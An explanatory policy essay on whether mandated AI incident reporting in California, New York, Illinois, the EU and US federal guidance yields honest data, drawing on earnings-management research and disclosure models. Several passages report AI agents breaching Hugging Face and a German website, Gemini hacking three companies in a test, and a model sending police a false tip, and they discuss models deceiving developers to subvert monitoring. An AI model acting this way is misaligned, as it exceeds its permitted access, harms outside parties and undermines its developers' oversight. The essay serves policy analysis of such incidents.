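# Does Mandated AI Incident Reporting Produce Honest Data or Strategic Disclosure?

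## What AI developers must report, and the steps from an event to a filed report

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority when an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines and hospitals have had to report incidents for decades, but the duty is new for AI developers. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. These rules apply mainly to "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

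Legislators want these reports because they know little about how advanced AI fails. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Californian law for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. California's law has companies produce the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. But the company that files a report also notices the event, decides whether the law covers it and writes the description. Its reports may be candid, or they may be strategic disclosure, which means choosing what to report, when and under what label to serve the company's interests, whether or not the choice breaks a rule.

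A company's room for such choices depends first on the wording of its duty to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. For its own purposes, it used a broad definition that covers any event that caused real-world harm and any near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. Legislators have defined the term more narrowly. An event that meets the legal definition is a reportable incident, and the reporting threshold is the point, in harm, size or time, at which the duty begins.

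### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, obliges developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The full text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, gives four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), or the theft or alteration of those weights, if death or bodily injury results;
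- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

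Deception is the only one of the four incident types that requires no actual harm, so a near miss can qualify only as deception. The deception must occur outside any evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act sets no threshold for "materially". In practice, the developer will be the first to judge whether an event meets that standard, and will often be the only one with the evidence to do so.

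A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both periods run from discovery, so neither deadline applies to an incident that nobody notices. The report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Act does not require developers to analyze causes or preserve logs. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

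The public will see very little of what is reported. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public file reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES or the state attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly anonymised and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed since the last one. The summary must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because incidents are counted by when Cal OES reviews them, a November event reviewed in February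 will count in the later summary, so a change between two consecutive years may not reflect a real trend.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* backs the reporting duty with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. The penalty applies to "large" frontier developers, a class that starts at $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under this section if it doesn't. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for a bigger company the share is smaller. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. It also protects certain employees who report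 dangers or violations, which gives the state a source of information other than the company's own filing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act's definitions use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and it exempts reports from the state's public records law. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report, compared with California's ordinary 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A unit of New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee incident reporting. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney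 general announced a dedicated enforcement team in November 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, with a 72-hour reporting window. In *AI Goes Off Script*, a survey of reporting rules for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) find that both states use essentially California's definition. They add that none of the known "breakouts", in which AI agents escaped their test environments or broke into outside systems, has clearly met it.

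### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires these reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days.

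Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads directly or indirectly to one of four results: the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the Californian list. A single serious injury is enough, however the model contributed to it, and so is a violation of rights that injures nobody. But the harm must have happened, so near misses are not covered.

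The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, sets specific deadlines in place of "undue delay". Developers may sign the code to show that they comply. A signatory has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach, ten on a death, and fifteen on serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. A developer should therefore add to its European file over time, whereas its Californian file can end with the first short statement.

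The five-day category fits poorly with the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include them, but the guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta point out. A developer whose agent breaks into another firm's computers without injuring anyone or disabling anything vital can therefore argue, with some support in the Act's text, that it does not have to report the break-in.

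Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's yearly turnover worldwide, whichever is more. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

### Federal arrangements in the United States

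No federal law creates a general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), an explainer for Reuters, lists older rules that may apply in some cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires firms to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may not have to disclose it if there is no breach, investor impact or consumer harm.

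In autumn 2026 the White House began to build a voluntary system on top of this, through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, in charge of building a reporting system through which laboratories would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

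A day later, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become an incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions in a web page the agent reads, do not qualify, because somebody did instruct the agent. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the document also opens channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance contains the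 widest definition now in official American use, but all of it is voluntary.

By mid-November, the task force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent that relies on an unnamed official. Such a limit would be a form of safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report from some penalties or liability. Each agency decides whether and how to follow the advice.

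A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override state law on AI incident reporting if passed, and its sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes among those it would displace, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

### From an event to a number

Suppose that an AI agent does something its developer did not intend. Before that event can add one to any official count, somebody at the company, or a monitoring system, has to notice it. Staff then have to compare what they know with the legal definition and conclude that it fits. Finally the company has to send the report. Events drop out at each step, and the number that reaches the authority is a product:

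*Reported count = true events × share detected × share classed as reportable × share filed*

Each share applies to the events that remain after the previous step. Under this formula, the number of filed reports can rise even when fewer events occur. For example, a company might have 100 events in one year and, after improving safety, 80 the next. If better monitoring also raises the share of events it detects from 60% to 90%, and nothing else changes, it detects 72 events in the second year, up from 60 in the first, and files more reports.

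| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True events | 100 | 80 |
| Detected | 60 (60%) | 72 (90%) |
| Classed as reportable | 18 (30%) | 21.6 (30%) |
| Filed | 16.2 (90%) | 19.4 (90%) |

Reports rise by 20%, from about 16 to about 19, even though events fall by 20%, because the share of events detected grows by half (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). In general, if the other shares stay the same, the count rises whenever detection improves by a larger factor than events decline. An official who used the count to measure danger would rate this company worse even though it had become safer and better at detecting events.

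An outsider cannot tell from the number of reports alone how many events occurred or what share of them the company detected. If the 30% and 90% rates stay the same, 16 reports could come from 60 events, all of which the company detected, or from 200 events, of which it detected 60. Working backwards from the count requires separate evidence on at least three of the four unknowns, and California's yearly summary is not required to provide any.

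In practice, the shares vary with severity, since a fatal accident is far harder to overlook than an agent that quietly copies a file. A nervous company may also report events that fall below the threshold, so errors can raise the count as well as lower it.

Classification is probably the most important step at present. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but Californian officials placed the breach below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. If California's definition excludes nearly every event of this type, the reported count will be close to zero whether ten such events happened or a thousand. A blank first summary from Cal OES would therefore be weak evidence of either safety or concealment.

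### Four causes of a wrong count

A count can mislead for four reasons, and they differ in who is to blame and what might put them right.

The most innocent reason for a late or missing report is that the developer has not detected the event. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard in early October, so most of the delay passed before anyone at the company knew about the event. If a law's reporting deadline runs from discovery, those weeks would not count as lateness, and an event that was never detected would not appear in the figures. Penalties for late filing do not address this problem, but better monitoring would.

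Companies have lawful discretion in how they classify events. Phrases such as "loss of control" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" leave honest people room to disagree, and a company's lawyers will usually know which reading suits their client. In the first year of the earlier example, the company detected 60 events. If a neutral reader of the statute would class 24 of them as reportable and the company classes 18, six events go unreported without a lie or a breach of the rules that anyone could readily prove. The low share of events reported does not by itself show that the company managed its count, because most of the other 36 events may not have belonged in it. The relevant measure is the gap between the company's reading and a neutral one, which outsiders cannot calculate without seeing the events that the company left out.

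A developer can also lower its count of reported events by changing its behaviour. Sometimes this is what the legislator hoped for, as when a developer withdraws a dangerous agent and so has fewer events to report. But a developer could also reduce its monitoring and discover fewer of the events it would have to report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum for how much they must monitor. A developer could also run more of its risky trials as evaluations designed to elicit deception, which the definition exempts. Every report it files might then be accurate, but the total would still give a poor picture of how its models behave.

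In the plainest case, false statement, a company knows that an event is reportable and does not report it, or files a description it knows to be untrue. The law addresses this directly with fines for failure to report and, in California, a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Proving a violation of the California ban is harder because it has a good-faith exception. A doubtful classification is no offence if it is reasonable and sincerely held, so the attorney general would need evidence of what the company's staff knew and when.

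Accounting researchers have long studied this sort of discretion and changed behaviour in company accounts. They call it earnings management, which means using discretion in accounting or operations to make reported profit look as desired. It takes three main forms. In accrual management, the firm changes its estimates but not its business. If it expects customers to default on 5% of what they owe but books a loss of 3%, this year's profit rises, and the difference comes back as a cost when the customers fail to pay. In real-activity management, the firm changes the business itself. To avoid missing a profit target, it may cut research in the last quarter or offer discounts to pull next year's sales into this one. In classification shifting, the firm moves an item to a category that draws less attention, leaving total profit and the business unchanged. For example, it may label an ordinary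 running cost as a one-off charge so that the "core" profit investors watch looks healthier. A firm can often do any of these without breaking an accounting rule. It commits fraud when it records something it knows to be false, but regulators and companies regularly disagree about where that point lies.

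## The case that labs will manage their reports as firms manage earnings

Critics of AI labs (companies that develop frontier models) expect them to use similar discretion when they report incidents. A lab discovers and describes its own incidents, and disclosing them exposes it to bad press, lost customers and attention from regulators. In doubtful cases, its staff therefore have a reason to lean towards the interpretation that does their employer less harm, and officials and the public rarely have the logs needed to check the lab's account.

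An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) objects that the companies racing to build the most powerful models are also "deciding which failures matter" and what the public learns about them. Barton-Cooper's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the same conflict of interest over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Outside researchers report jailbreaks to developers, who grade the severity on private scales that differ between companies. Barton-Cooper writes that developers are "incentivized to downplay" the severity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

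These critics say labs have both a motive and an opportunity to manage their reports. Most of the evidence on what managers do when they have both comes from corporate finance, where researchers have asked executives directly.

### What finance chiefs admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 companies, 312 of which they could identify as publicly traded. They asked only about conduct that accounting rules permit. Among executives at the public companies, 78% said their company would sacrifice economic value to avoid uneven profits (52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount).

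The researchers also asked executives what their company would do if quarterly profit was about to miss its target. About 80% said it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even at a small loss of value. Only 8% would alter accounting assumptions, though 40% would book revenue early if the rules allowed either quarter. The researchers then asked about a project with a 16% return at a company whose capital cost 12%, so the project was worth accepting. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if profit would still match analysts' forecasts, but at 59% if the project would push profit ten cents a share below them.

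One executive explained why companies fear narrowly missing an earnings target: "if you see one cockroach, you immediately assume that there are hundreds". A lab's managers could easily fear that their first incident report would be read the same way.

Only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and their answers concern hypothetical cases. They may also have found it easier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting the books, particularly so soon after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. But published accounts contain suspiciously few small losses, which suggests that the answers reflect what firms actually do.

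To estimate how common earnings management is, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Earnings Quality*, asked chief financial officers (CFOs) about companies in general, since few would admit to misreporting at their own. The 169 CFOs of public companies estimated, on average, that 18.4% of companies in any given year use discretion within the rules to misrepresent their performance, and that such a company typically misstates about 10% of its earnings per share. CFOs of private companies put the share of companies at 30%. *The Misrepresentation of Earnings* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2016) gives rounded figures of 20% and 10% for nearly 400 CFOs, but it appears to draw on the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

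If a fifth of companies misstate a tenth of their earnings, about 2% of all earnings is misstated, which Dichev and colleagues call relatively modest. Auditors check company accounts against detailed standards, but incident reports go through no comparable check, so the distortion in them could be larger. But it could also be smaller, because labs have no quarterly incident target to hit, and such targets drive much of earnings management. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much labs would distort their reports.

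In an interview for the same study, one CFO recalled a quarter in which earnings were heading for $1.50 a share and the company could have reported anything from $1.45 to $1.55. Managers went through their estimates one by one, asking "where do we want the number to be within that range?" A lab that must judge whether an incident "materially" increased a risk also has a range of defensible answers to choose from.

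### A model of reporting bias

Readers who know that companies shade their reports may be able to correct for it. The accounting theorists Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) modeled the conditions under which they can. Two sets of lecture slides, Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015) and Jiang's *Module 4* (2025), derive the model step by step.

In the simplest version, a manager knows the firm's true profit and adds a bias, *b*, to the report. Investors see only the report, and the share price rises by β for each extra unit of reported profit. Each unit of price is worth *k* to the manager, for instance through stock options. Bias costs the manager *cb²/2*, where *c* sets how quickly the cost climbs. The manager chooses *b* to maximise:

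*k × price − cb²/2*

One more unit of bias brings in *kβ* and adds *cb* to the cost. The manager stops where the two are equal, which gives:

*b = kβ/c*

Managers bias their reports more when they gain more from a higher share price, when investors give the report more weight, and when the penalty for misreporting is lighter. A very small bias brings almost no penalty, so any manager who gains from a higher share price will inflate the report a little.

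In one example, a firm's profit averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and its manager has *k* = 10 and *c* = 1. If investors know *k* and *c*, they can calculate the bias and subtract it. The price then moves one for one with the report (β = 1), and the bias is 10. The manager reports a true profit of 100 as 110, at a cost of 50, and investors still value it at 100. Reporting honestly would not help the manager, because investors who saw a report of 100 would subtract 10 and infer a profit of 90.

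Now suppose investors know only that *k* averages 10 across managers, with a standard deviation of 6.25. They can subtract the average bias but not the bias of a particular firm. A high report could come from a profitable firm or from a manager with a lot to gain, so investors give it less weight. In Jiang's version of the model:

*β = variance of profit ÷ (variance of profit + variance of bias)*

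With these numbers β is 0.8. The bias is then 0.8*k*, its variance is (0.8 × 6.25)² = 25, and 100 ÷ (100 + 25) gives 0.8 again. Two quite different firms can now file the same report:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| True profit | 105 | 100 |
| Manager's gain per unit of price (*k*) | 10 | 16.25 |
| Bias (0.8*k*) | 8 | 13 |
| Reported profit | 113 | 113 |
| Investors' estimate | 104 | 104 |

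Investors expect a report of 108 on average, since the average bias is 8. A report of 113 is 5 higher, and they attribute 80% of the difference to higher profit, which raises their estimate from 100 to 104. They therefore undervalue Firm A by 1 and overvalue Firm B by 4, and they cannot tell the two apart. Across all firms, the reports leave a fifth of the original variance in profit unexplained, whereas they left none unexplained when investors knew *k*.

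The report is less informative when *k* is unknown, even though the average bias is smaller (8, compared with 10), because readers cannot predict how large the bias will be. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) traces misreporting to managers' better information and to incentives that outsiders cannot observe. Jiang cites some empirical support, a 2018 study in which Ferri and colleagues used new disclosures about executive pay in 2006 to confirm that investors respond more to earnings when they know more about managers' incentives. A higher cost of misreporting also helps. Doubling *c* in the example cuts the average bias from 8 to about 4.6 and the unexplained variance from 20% to about 8%.

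For an AI lab, the equivalent of a firm's share price is the trust of regulators, customers and investors, and the lab's reports will usually be biased towards fewer or milder incidents. Outsiders can guess the direction of the bias, but the strength of the incentive depends on things labs keep private, such as how close a launch is or whether a large customer might leave. Some labs may even gain from over-reporting, if it makes them look responsible. Officials who assume an average amount of under-reporting will therefore be too harsh on a candid lab and too lenient on an evasive one.

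The model also depends on a report being filed. Public companies publish their profits every quarter, good or bad, but a lab files nothing if it decides that nothing reportable has happened. An official would then have no figure to correct, even if they knew the lab's incentives exactly.

### From managed earnings to managed incidents

Each form of earnings management has a counterpart in incident reporting:

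| In company accounts | In incident reports |
|---|---|
| Classification shifting: labelling an ordinary cost as a one-off | Narrow classification: recording an incident as a software bug or a test result |
| Accrual management: using estimates to move a loss into a later period | Delay: treating an event as "under investigation" so that the deadline starts later |
| Real-activity management: cutting research to raise this quarter's profit | Less monitoring: looking for fewer incidents so that fewer come to light |

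Classifying incidents narrowly is the easiest of these to defend, because the definitions are new and untested. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, considers it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach triggered mandatory reporting under the state laws, although California's officials judged that it fell below their threshold. A lab that reads the definitions as narrowly as possible may therefore be right.

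Delay is harder to judge from outside, since an investigation takes time whether or not the company is stalling. Graham and colleagues found both reasons for delay. Of the executives who said their companies released good news faster than bad, two-thirds said bad news takes longer to analyse. But several CFOs admitted in interviews to holding bad news back, hoping the problem would go away before the next required release. A postponed loss normally appears in a later period's accounts. A postponed incident report may also appear eventually, but by then the lab may have launched the model or closed a funding round.

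Labs may be most tempted to reduce monitoring, judging by the survey in which 80% of executives would cut spending and 8% would alter accounting assumptions. One CFO explained that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounting policies but cannot readily challenge decisions made in the ordinary course of business. A lab could similarly keep its logs for a shorter time or assign fewer people to odd alerts, and cite cost or privacy. But labs need monitoring to protect their own systems and products, so they are more likely to leave an ambiguous alert unexamined or put off an upgrade than to switch monitoring off.

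Incident reports also lack a safeguard that company accounts have. Reported profit must eventually show up as cash, and as one CFO told Dichev and colleagues, "Eventually absence of cash flows always catches up with you." An agent that deceives its developer inside the company's own network, and does no damage, may leave no evidence that an outsider could ever find.

### Whether labs lose more from exposure than from candour

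Defenders of the labs can reply that this comparison understates the risk of being caught. There are only a few frontier labs, and journalists, rivals, researchers and their own employees watch them closely. If a hidden incident comes out later, the story will be about the concealment as well as the incident, so even a purely selfish lab might prefer to disclose it first.

Recent events give some support to the opposing view, that labs will report candidly. OpenAI itself published the Hugging Face breach, although California did not require a report, and let outside investigators in. Anthropic and Meta then publicised incidents of their own. Ordinary companies are often open about bad news too. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 27% of executives said their company released bad news faster than good, 21% said the reverse, and the rest saw no difference. Among those who released bad news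 faster, 77% said that it helped their reputation for accurate reporting, and the same share said that it reduced the risk of lawsuits. In theory, managers also gain less from biasing their reports when investors have better information of their own, because, as *How Much Does The Market Know* notes, those investors rely less on the reports.

The argument is convincing for incidents with an outside victim, who can go public if the lab does not, but much weaker for incidents that only the lab knows about. About 60% of the CFOs whom Dichev and colleagues surveyed thought managers misrepresent earnings because they expect to escape detection. One interviewee said that analysts would probably catch a persistent offender but miss an occasional one. Even an outside victim does not guarantee prompt disclosure. Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed episode in May in which agents had hijacked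 a German website.

Some labs are also likely to be more candid than others. Sales were shrinking by 0.9% at companies that released bad news more slowly than good, and growing by 9.4% at those that released bad news faster. If labs follow the same pattern, those already in trouble will account for a disproportionate share of the missing reports.

A lab can also disclose an event but manage what people learn about it. One CFO told Graham and colleagues that breaking bad news first lets a company put it in the best possible light. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, the research groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess its safeguards or how well it handled the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel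 of the policy group Encode AI, praised their work but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for these limits, such as legal exposure, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

Because there are so few frontier labs, each one is easier to watch, but its figures are harder to check because there are few others to compare them with. CFOs named a gap between a company and its peers as one of the two most common warning signs of managed earnings. An analyst can compare a retailer with dozens of others that follow the same accounting rules. Frontier labs grade severity on their own scales, and California will combine their reports into an anonymous total.

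## The case for enforced mandates and the case for protected reporting

Some people accept that AI companies have a motive to slant their reports but still expect reporting laws to produce useful data. One group favors enforcement because it thinks companies will report accurately if inaccurate reports are likely to be caught. Another favors protection because it thinks companies that expect punishment will report as little as they can, and will be more candid if they can report confidentially and without adding to their legal risk.

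### Trust but verify

The main argument for California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics prepared at the governor's request before the legislature passed SB 53. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain in their Carnegie study that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and supply the evidence that public bodies then check.

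The case for enforced incident reporting resembles the case for tax audits. A tax office inspects only a small share of returns, but the chance of an inspection gives everyone a reason to be accurate. Similarly, a lab's staff would probably write a more careful report if they knew an official might check it against the company's logs or a victim's account.

Some evidence suggests that mandates can work this way. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries, cites a 2023 study by Kesari of American data-breach laws. Where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Because consumers made these complaints, companies could not have lowered the figure by relabelling their incidents.

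The same study also found that the mandate helped only with events that the law clearly covered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

In California, the "verify" half is unfinished. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 does not require companies to keep logs, so an official who doubts a report may have nothing to compare it with. Independent people to do the checking are also in short supply. After working on the Carnegie study, one writer moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the study, but they suggest that regulators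 and labs recruit from the same small pool. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) ask New York to adopt strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

According to Fischer and Presta, the European AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation.

### When silence counts as bad news

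In one economic theory, companies disclose bad news even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In both, buyers assume that a seller who stays silent has something to hide, so nearly every seller discloses.

Suppose that 100 labs have each had one incident, and that customers know this. The damage ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and each lab can prove how bad its own incident was. If every lab stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 50, so every lab with damage below 50 would gain by disclosing. Once those labs had disclosed, the damage at the silent labs would range from 50 to 100, and customers would assume 75. Labs with damage between 50 and 75 would then disclose too. This would continue until every lab except the worst had a reason to disclose.

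This result depends on customers knowing that there is something to disclose. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails when they don't know, because a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. AI customers usually don't know. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Until then, most people had no reason to find Google's silence suspicious.

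To adapt Dye's argument to the example, suppose that 20 of the 100 labs had no incident and cannot prove it, while the damage at the other 80 still ranges evenly from 0 to 100. The 40 labs with damage below 50 disclose it, and the other 40, whose damage averages 75, stay silent. Customers cannot tell these 40 from the 20 labs that had no incident, so they assume that every silent lab has the average damage of all 60, which is 50 (40 × 75 ÷ 60). A lab with damage of 90 is therefore better off silent, because customers assume its damage is 50.

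The rarer incidents are, the more of them stay hidden:

| Labs with an incident (of 100) | Disclose | Stay silent | Share hidden | Damage customers assume at a silent lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 33 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% | 10 |

In each row, labs hide the worst incidents. When most labs have had no incidents, customers think well of a lab that reports nothing, so only a lab with a trivial incident would improve its reputation by disclosing it.

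Grossman and Milgrom's result also requires disclosures that cost nothing and that readers can verify. Incident reports meet neither condition, since a company can lose customers by disclosing an incident and California requires only a short statement, which readers can't verify.

Inspection could bring the theory closer to working. If outsiders regularly examined labs' logs, a lab with no incidents could prove it, and customers could again suspect a lab that refused to show its record. A duty to report does not achieve this by itself, because a lab with no incidents and a lab that hides them both file nothing.

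### How likely exposure has to be

If customers do not punish silence, the state has to. A simple model shows how likely exposure must be before a lab prefers to disclose. Let *D* be what the lab loses by disclosing an incident, through lost customers, bad press and lawsuits. If the lab conceals the incident, outsiders discover it with probability *p*. The lab then loses *D* anyway and also pays a fine, *F*. With probability 1 − *p* nobody finds out, and the lab loses nothing. The expected cost of concealment is therefore *p(D + F)*, and a lab that cares only about money discloses when:

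*D ≤ p(D + F)*

Rearranged, the lab discloses if *p* is at least *D/(D + F)*.

If disclosure costs $50 million and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum per violation, then *p* must be at least 50/51, or about 98%. If the fine is $1.2 billion, *p* only has to be 50/1,250, or 4%. That is the European maximum, 3% of turnover, for a company that turns over $40 billion a year. These figures are illustrative, since nobody outside the labs knows what disclosure costs them and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

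The model leaves out the extra damage that a cover-up does to a company's reputation. If an exposed cover-up would cost the lab another $100 million, the required probability under California's fine drops from 98% to about 33% (50/151). California's small fine may therefore matter less than the risk of a scandal, at least for a lab that depends on public trust.

Definitions also matter to this condition because *F* is zero for any event the law does not cover, however high the fines. A lab that faces no extra scandal will disclose such an event only if exposure is certain. In practice, *F* should also be lower than the statutory figure, since violations are hard to prove.

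Several kinds of people can expose an incident. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent AI incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from the labs. In aviation, one study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of them. Deception inside a lab is the only type of incident that California's law covers before anyone is harmed. It usually has no outside witnesses, so *p* is probably lowest for this type.

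Labs can also lower *p* by keeping fewer records. Wei and Heim cite research finding that firms may do this deliberately if they fear that incident reports will appear in later lawsuits. With the $1.2 billion fine and a 10% chance of exposure, concealment has an expected cost of $125 million, so the lab discloses. If keeping fewer logs cuts that chance to 3%, the expected cost falls to $37.5 million, and concealing becomes cheaper than disclosing. A large fine therefore works only if the state also requires labs to keep the evidence.

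### The case for protecting those who report

Advocates of protected reporting start from why officials want the information. Wei and Heim distinguish between safety learning, or finding out why failures happen so that others can prevent them, and accountability, or holding somebody responsible. Few systems do both well. Someone who might cause the next accident is a good source for safety learning, but has little reason to talk to an agency that might fine them.

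Much of what can be learned comes from incidents that it would make little sense to punish. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not face penalties. An authority that received reports only of deaths and billion-dollar losses would have few cases to study, and the reports would come too late to help the victims.

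Fear of legal consequences is a common reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if nobody could use the report in court. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and a physician who fears for their career is in a different position from a company with a legal department. But companies also learn about incidents from individuals. Wei and Heim note that when the government requires an organisation to pass on reports with names attached, fear of reprisal can reduce internal reporting. An engineer who fears reprisal may never mention a strange log entry, so it can go unreported even if the company conceals nothing.

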